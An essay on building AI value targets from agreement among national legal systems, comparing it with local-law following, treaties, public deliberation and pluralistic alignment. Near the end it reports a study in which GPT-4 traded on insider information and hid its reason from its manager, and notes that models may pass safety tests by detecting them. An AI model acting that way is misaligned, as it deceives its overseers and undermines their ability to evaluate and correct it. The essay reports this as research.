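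Another danger is that developers will declare their own principles acceptable to everyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's earlier work on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and people could say the same to a company that told them what they would have agreed to. Comparative law can at least help developers test their claims. A developer who believes a principle is acceptable to all can look for societies whose laws reject it and ask people there, including those with no power over the law, what they have against it. Some may have an objection the developer had not considered. Others may object only because, like the slave-trading nations in Marshall's court, they profit from the practice the principle would forbid.

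## How could legal agreement be written into an AI's instructions, and what would it settle?

A developer who doubts that agreement among legal systems has any authority could still compile the norms they share and ask what an AI system would do with them. Comparative lawyers already have most of the methods. But each step involves a choice that affects the final list, and nobody could tell from the list which choices the developer had made.

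### From laws to instructions

The procedure has six steps:

1. **Choose the legal orders.** The easiest sample is the state law of the 193 UN members. Adding religious and customary orders brings in rules that many people actually live by, but then the developer has to decide how many orders there are.
2. **State the problems.** Lawyers from several traditions write specific cases and fix the wording before anyone looks up the answers.
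3. **Code the responses.** For each case, researchers record the written rule, the outcome that local lawyers expect and the reason they give. "The law permits this", "the law is silent" and "we could not find out" need separate codes, or the developer will mistake ignorance for permission.
4. **Set a threshold.** The developer decides how much agreement a norm needs and how much each legal order counts.
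5. **Write the surviving norms as instructions.**
6. **Provide for revision.**

In Step 5, the developer must adapt the law rather than just copy it. A fraud statute defines whom a court can punish, usually only people who knew a statement was false or meant to deceive. Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts such as intent were made for humans and may not suit AI systems. A developer might therefore replace "do not knowingly deceive buyers" with "do not write a claim about a product that the available evidence contradicts". This version is easier to test, but no legislature enacted it. The developer must also specify whether the system should follow an instruction's literal wording or its purpose, which lawyers disagree about even within one country.

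A shared list is harder to revise than one country's law, which legislatures and courts keep up to date as part of their ordinary work. At a threshold of 75%, a norm needs the support of 145 of the 193 states. If 150 states have it, six repeals anywhere would remove it from the list. Updating the list could also become circular. If many legislatures use the same few AI models to draft their statutes, their laws may grow more alike for that reason alone, and a developer who repeated the survey would partly be measuring the models' influence. Nay has argued that only humans should make law, so that it continues to express human views.

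### Who counts, and for how much?

Suppose 150 of the 193 states have a certain norm. With one vote per state, support is 78%, so the norm passes a 75% threshold. If votes are weighted by population and India and China are among the other 43 states, the norm fails, because those two countries have about 35% of the world's people and support can be at most 65%. Weighting by population could also let a norm pass when more than 160 states reject it, because the 30 or so largest states contain about three quarters of the world's people.

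A developer worried about copying might instead give each family of legal systems an equal vote. Suppose five families have 90, 60, 20, 13 and 10 states, of which 80, 55, 8, 4 and 3 respectively have the norm. The total is still 150 states, but the average support across families is only 56%.

Each weighting has a rationale and a flaw. One vote per state respects the legal equality of states, but gives a citizen of Tuvalu more than 100,000 times the weight of a citizen of India. Weighting by population corrects this, but counts more than a billion Chinese people as supporters of laws they had no chance to vote on. Weighting by legal family reduces the effect of countries copying each other's laws, but the result depends on how someone chose to group legal systems into families.

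How the developer codes each country's law also affects the result. If the proposed norm is that states must not execute people for ordinary crimes, 61% of the 199 countries in Amnesty International's figures for the end of 2025 have it in law. The figure rises to 73% if the developer also counts countries that keep the death penalty in law but have stopped using it. A 70% threshold would therefore include the norm only under the second coding, and a 75% threshold would exclude it under both.

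No threshold of agreement is safe in every case. A very high one leaves out protections that a minority of governments refuse to grant, such as a ban on the slave trade in 1825. A low one lets in prejudices that most governments share. A developer could require less agreement for norms that protect people from serious harm than for norms that restrict what people may say. That seems sensible, but the developer would have to decide which harms are serious before seeing any survey results.

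### Three uses for the list

The developer could use the surviving norms as a **complete value target**, so that the system acts only on them. The developer would then need a rule for whether the system may do anything the list doesn't mention or only what it approves. The list would also supply few aims, because shared law consists largely of prohibitions, and the undisputed values that Geoffrey Miller worried about may never have needed a law. Such a target would rule out defrauding users but give the system little reason to help them.

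Alternatively, the list could serve as a minimum that the system must not breach, with everything else coming from users' instructions and the developer's other principles. Those sources can fill gaps in the list, so omissions do less damage. But a bad norm included by mistake does more damage, because no other value can override it.

The developer could also treat agreement as **evidence** to weigh alongside other sources, such as moral argument and the views of the people affected. The system could then reject a bad norm when there were better reasons against it. But somebody has to decide how much weight agreement deserves, and a user with a clever argument might persuade the system to ignore agreement entirely.

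Two requests show how much depends on this choice. In one, a supplement company asks an AI system for an advertisement that cites a nonexistent clinical trial as proof that its pills reverse diabetes. In the other, a user asks for a comic sketch that mocks the founder of a religion.

Nearly all legal systems condemn false advertising, whether as fraud, a breach of consumer law or a sin. They agree less about vaguer claims. American courts usually tolerate a boast such as "the best vitamins in the world" because they assume no buyer relies on it, while German courts have often required proof from companies that claim to lead their market.

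Legal systems disagree much more about the sketch. The Pew Research Center found that 79 of 198 countries and territories, or 40%, had laws or policies against blasphemy in 2019. In Pakistan, insulting the Prophet Muhammad can carry the death penalty. Neither a ban on blasphemy, at 40%, nor the absence of one, at 60%, would pass a 75% threshold. Freedom of expression would pass, since 97% of constitutions protect it or freedom of the press. But more than a third of countries must have both that protection and a ban on blasphemy, so agreement on the right doesn't settle whether it covers the sketch.

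| Use of the list | False advertisement | Religious satire |
|---|---|---|
| Complete target | Refuse | Depends entirely on the rule for silence |
| Minimum | Refuse, though other values may favour offering an honest advertisement | No objection, so the user's wishes and the developer's other principles decide |
| Evidence | Refuse with high confidence | A weak reason for care, which other reasons can outweigh |

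Shared law sets one limit on satire. If the sketch urged its audience to attack worshippers, it would be incitement to violence, which is a crime almost everywhere. Most requests for religious jokes fall well short of that limit, so the developer needs another basis for deciding how the AI should respond to them.

### What developers do now

Anthropic once used something close to such a list. The original constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from sources as different as Apple's terms of service. One principle was to prefer the response that most respected freedom of thought, expression and religion. Another was to prefer the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. These two principles conflict in the case of the religious sketch. Anthropic's training method applied one principle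 at a time, so the text didn't settle which should take priority. Kolt and colleagues say that the original gave little guidance on such conflicts and that the revised version is meant to correct this.

Anthropic's revised version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), no longer includes the principles based on the Universal Declaration. It relies more on explanation and judgement, and treats the rule of law as one value among many. It asks Claude to support checks on power even where no law requires them, since laws can fail or change for the worse.

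Human agreement has a larger role. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to keep, as a strong default, to basic norms that most people accept, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. If moral reasoning leads Claude into serious conflict with those norms, it should suspect the reasoning. This uses agreement as evidence, but the agreement is in what people believe rather than in what legislatures enact. Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits as a minimum, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. It chose these limits itself, though most governments would probably endorse them.

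OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, in 2024, had a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* explains that under this rule a model should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. In a later version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised to be open about significant changes to a model's behaviour, including changes made because of local laws, especially where these could affect human rights. This promise implies that obeying a country's law can conflict with respecting its people's rights.

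In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Honesty and harm minimisation both count against the false advertisement. The satire is less clear, because the system could apply the norms of the writer's community or those of the believers' community.

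Law still has a place in the new version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the highest-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override, now put more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws or exposing private information. He thinks this is a bad change, partly because it makes preventing physical harm less prominent. According to a passage he quotes, a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what people really want or what future society should choose. This would count against a system that worked out humanity's values from legal agreement on its own and then overrode a user, but not obviously against a published list that people could criticise.

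### Following local law

The main rival proposal in legal alignment is that an AI system should obey the law that applies where it operates. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter defend a version of this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law, even when the people they serve order it. A ruler who wants to do something illegal currently needs officials and soldiers to carry it out, and some may refuse. O'Keefe and his coauthors fear that "AI henchmen" would carry out such orders. They also want legislatures to impose legal duties on AI agents directly.

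Boeglin wants developers to use law as a "coach" as well as an umpire. He divides alignment into four problems: keeping a system under control, deciding whom it should serve, working out what that person wants, and giving it ethical limits. A country's law can help with all four, because it covers matters such as how much authority an agent has and how to interpret an unclear instruction. A list of prohibitions that countries share helps mainly with ethical limits.

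Local law is also more detailed than shared law, and courts can settle disputes about it. In almost any country, a system that followed local law would have a clear rule for the false advertisement. Local law would also determine how the system handled the request for satire, but the result would differ between Denmark, which repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, and Pakistan. Following the law in Pakistan would protect the user from prosecution, but the system would be helping to enforce a law that many people regard as unjust.

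Even finding the applicable law can be difficult. Kolt and colleagues suggest using location data, information about the user and contracts that specify a jurisdiction. But if a Danish comedian uses an American model to write a sketch that people watch in Pakistan, three countries have some connection to it. A shared list avoids this problem for the questions it covers, because the answers are the same everywhere.

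### Treaties, deliberation and pluralism

Human rights treaties are another source of common rules. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes basing safety constraints on negative rights, which require others not to interfere with a person. Treaties have an advantage over a survey because governments have already agreed on the wording and official bodies interpret it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2011 that blasphemy bans are incompatible with the treaty, except in narrow cases such as incitement to hatred or violence. This interpretation largely answers the question about satire, which a count of laws leaves open.

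The committee reached this answer by reasoning about what free expression requires, and many governments that signed the treaty have kept their bans. A developer that follows the committee is therefore relying more on its reasoning than on agreement among governments. Treaties also contain little that applies to the false advertisement, and they impose duties mainly on states, so a developer would have to adapt them much as it would adapt criminal law.

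A developer could also take rules from the public instead of from lawmakers. Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements of their own and cast 38,252 votes. The company found wide agreement on most statements, although participants fell into two opinion groups. It turned the results into a constitution of 75 principles. One was to choose the response that was as honest and close to the truth as possible, which would count against the false advertisement. Another was to choose the least dangerous or hateful response, but supporters and opponents of the religious sketch would disagree about whether it is hateful.

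This method can reach values that legislation omits, such as kindness, and it doesn't depend on whether a government represents its people. But Anthropic consulted only Americans, and they had little chance to learn from one another's reasons, since each cast an average of about 34 votes on short statements. A legislature has longer to debate a bill, and its members usually know more about the consequences. This is the strongest part of Nay's case for legislation, at least for countries whose legislatures answer to voters.

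Pluralistic alignment doesn't try to reduce people's differing views to one answer. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A system can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as some population does.

Presenting several answers works well when a user asks whether it is wrong to mock a prophet, but if the user asks for a comedy sketch that does so, the system must either write it or refuse. Letting users choose a perspective would give a secular comedian and a devout teacher systems that behave differently, but it wouldn't settle how the comedian's system should treat believers. If a supplement company wants to invent a clinical trial, refusing would be better than offering a balanced range of views on fraud. Pluralism therefore suits disputed questions,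 but other requests call for a minimum standard, which shared law could partly supply.

### Asking people about cases

In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) proposes adding concrete cases to public deliberation. He criticises Anthropic's exercise for choosing principles by majority vote although substantial minorities disagreed, and for leaving the model to interpret them. H. L. A. Hart's example of a town that bans vehicles from its park shows why interpretation matters. The ban plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle or an ambulance on its way to a heart attack. Courts fill such gaps case by case, and each decision guides later ones.

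In Caputo's proposal, a person first picks a principle they might support, such as fairness. A language model then generates examples of the principle applied in different circumstances, and the person marks the ones that match what they meant. Finally, researchers look for people who chose different principles but judged similar cases the same way.

Suppose one participant chooses "respect what others hold sacred" and another chooses "protect free speech". They might both accept a sketch about a preacher who buys a private jet with his followers' donations, and both reject one that tells readers to spit on worshippers. The developer would then have two agreed examples to guide how the AI handles satire, even though the two principles still conflict.

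The method resembles the common core projects, except that Caputo would put the cases to the public instead of lawyers. A developer could ask both groups and use disagreements between them to find laws that people merely tolerate.

Caputo had not tested his proposal, and he acknowledges its limits. A model may generate mostly typical examples and miss the unusual ones that reveal disagreement. Some disputes are about values, so cases alone won't resolve them. Somebody must also decide which judgments count as precedents and what happens when they conflict. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares models to judges because past decisions often fit more than one rule, and something else has to decide between the rules. Two agreed sketches, for example, would fit many rules about satire.

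### Do models obey the laws they know?

These legal targets are useful only if models follow them. Kolt and colleagues point out that most legal tests for AI measure skill, such as passing a bar exam or finding a statute, rather than whether a system obeys the law while doing other tasks. They conclude that developers generally do not design current systems to comply with the law.

*SafeLawBench* (2025) tested 20 models with multiple-choice questions on legal standards relevant to safety. The average score was 68.8%, and no model scored above 80.5%. Models have improved greatly since then, but even a perfect score would only show that a model could recognise the lawful option in an exam.

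*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests conduct by giving AI agents ordinary requests that they can carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under European Union law, in areas such as data protection and discrimination. Researchers check what the agents do and whether including the relevant legislation in their instructions makes them more compliant. The second check is especially useful for a proposal to write norms into instructions, because it separates not knowing a rule from not following it.

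An AI model can recognise a rule and still break it. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2024), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn made GPT-4 a stock trader in a simulated company that was under pressure to make money. The model received a tip about a secret merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In most runs it traded on the tip anyway, then usually hid the real reason from its manager. Its written reasoning often acknowledged that the tip was inside information. The experiment tested one model, now outdated, in an artificial setting, so it is weak evidence about today's systems.

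Models' legal knowledge also varies by place. Damian Curran and colleagues tested this in *Place Matters* (2025) with a method from functionalist comparative law. They took everyday legal problems from Reddit posts and asked models for the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They checked the answers by hand for invented or false statements. The error rate differed significantly between the cities, though all three are in wealthy English-speaking countries with a common law tradition. The gap is probably wider for countries whose law is seldom online or in English.

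A developer extracting legal agreement would be tempted to have a model code the laws of all 193 states. If the model fills gaps in its information about Chad or Laos with French or American rules, the results will show agreement that doesn't exist. Local lawyers would have to check a sample of the entries, with extra attention to countries for which the model has little material.

### Understanding a law and caring about it

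When Nay first put his proposal online, a critic objected that it addressed the wrong problem. The critic argued that an advanced AI would very probably understand human law and human wishes without being specially taught, and the danger was that it might not care about them.

Another participant in the discussion defended Nay, while agreeing that getting a system to care about a goal it understands could be the hardest part of alignment. This participant replied that many arguments for AI risk also depend on the difficulty of specifying what people want, and that Nay was proposing one way to work on that separate task. AI researchers often call specifying the right target outer alignment, and getting a system to adopt it inner alignment.

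The reply is correct but limited. A system that faithfully pursued a badly chosen target could do great harm, so someone has to work on the target. But a better list of shared norms would not make an indifferent system follow them. The critic also doubted that law deserved special treatment, since an AI could also learn about human values from novels, conversations and observation. Nay answered with his argument about the authority of democratic law. That argument gives people a reason to prefer law as a target, but it would have no effect on a system indifferent to both law and legitimacy.

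A list of shared prohibitions may still help with inner alignment indirectly, because it is easier to test than a phrase like "human values". Testers could write a thousand requests for fraudulent advertisements, vary the product and the excuse, and count how many the system refused. But Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that some models can recognise a safety test. Refusing all thousand requests would therefore not show that a system had adopted the prohibition, since it might have learned to comply only when it detects a test.
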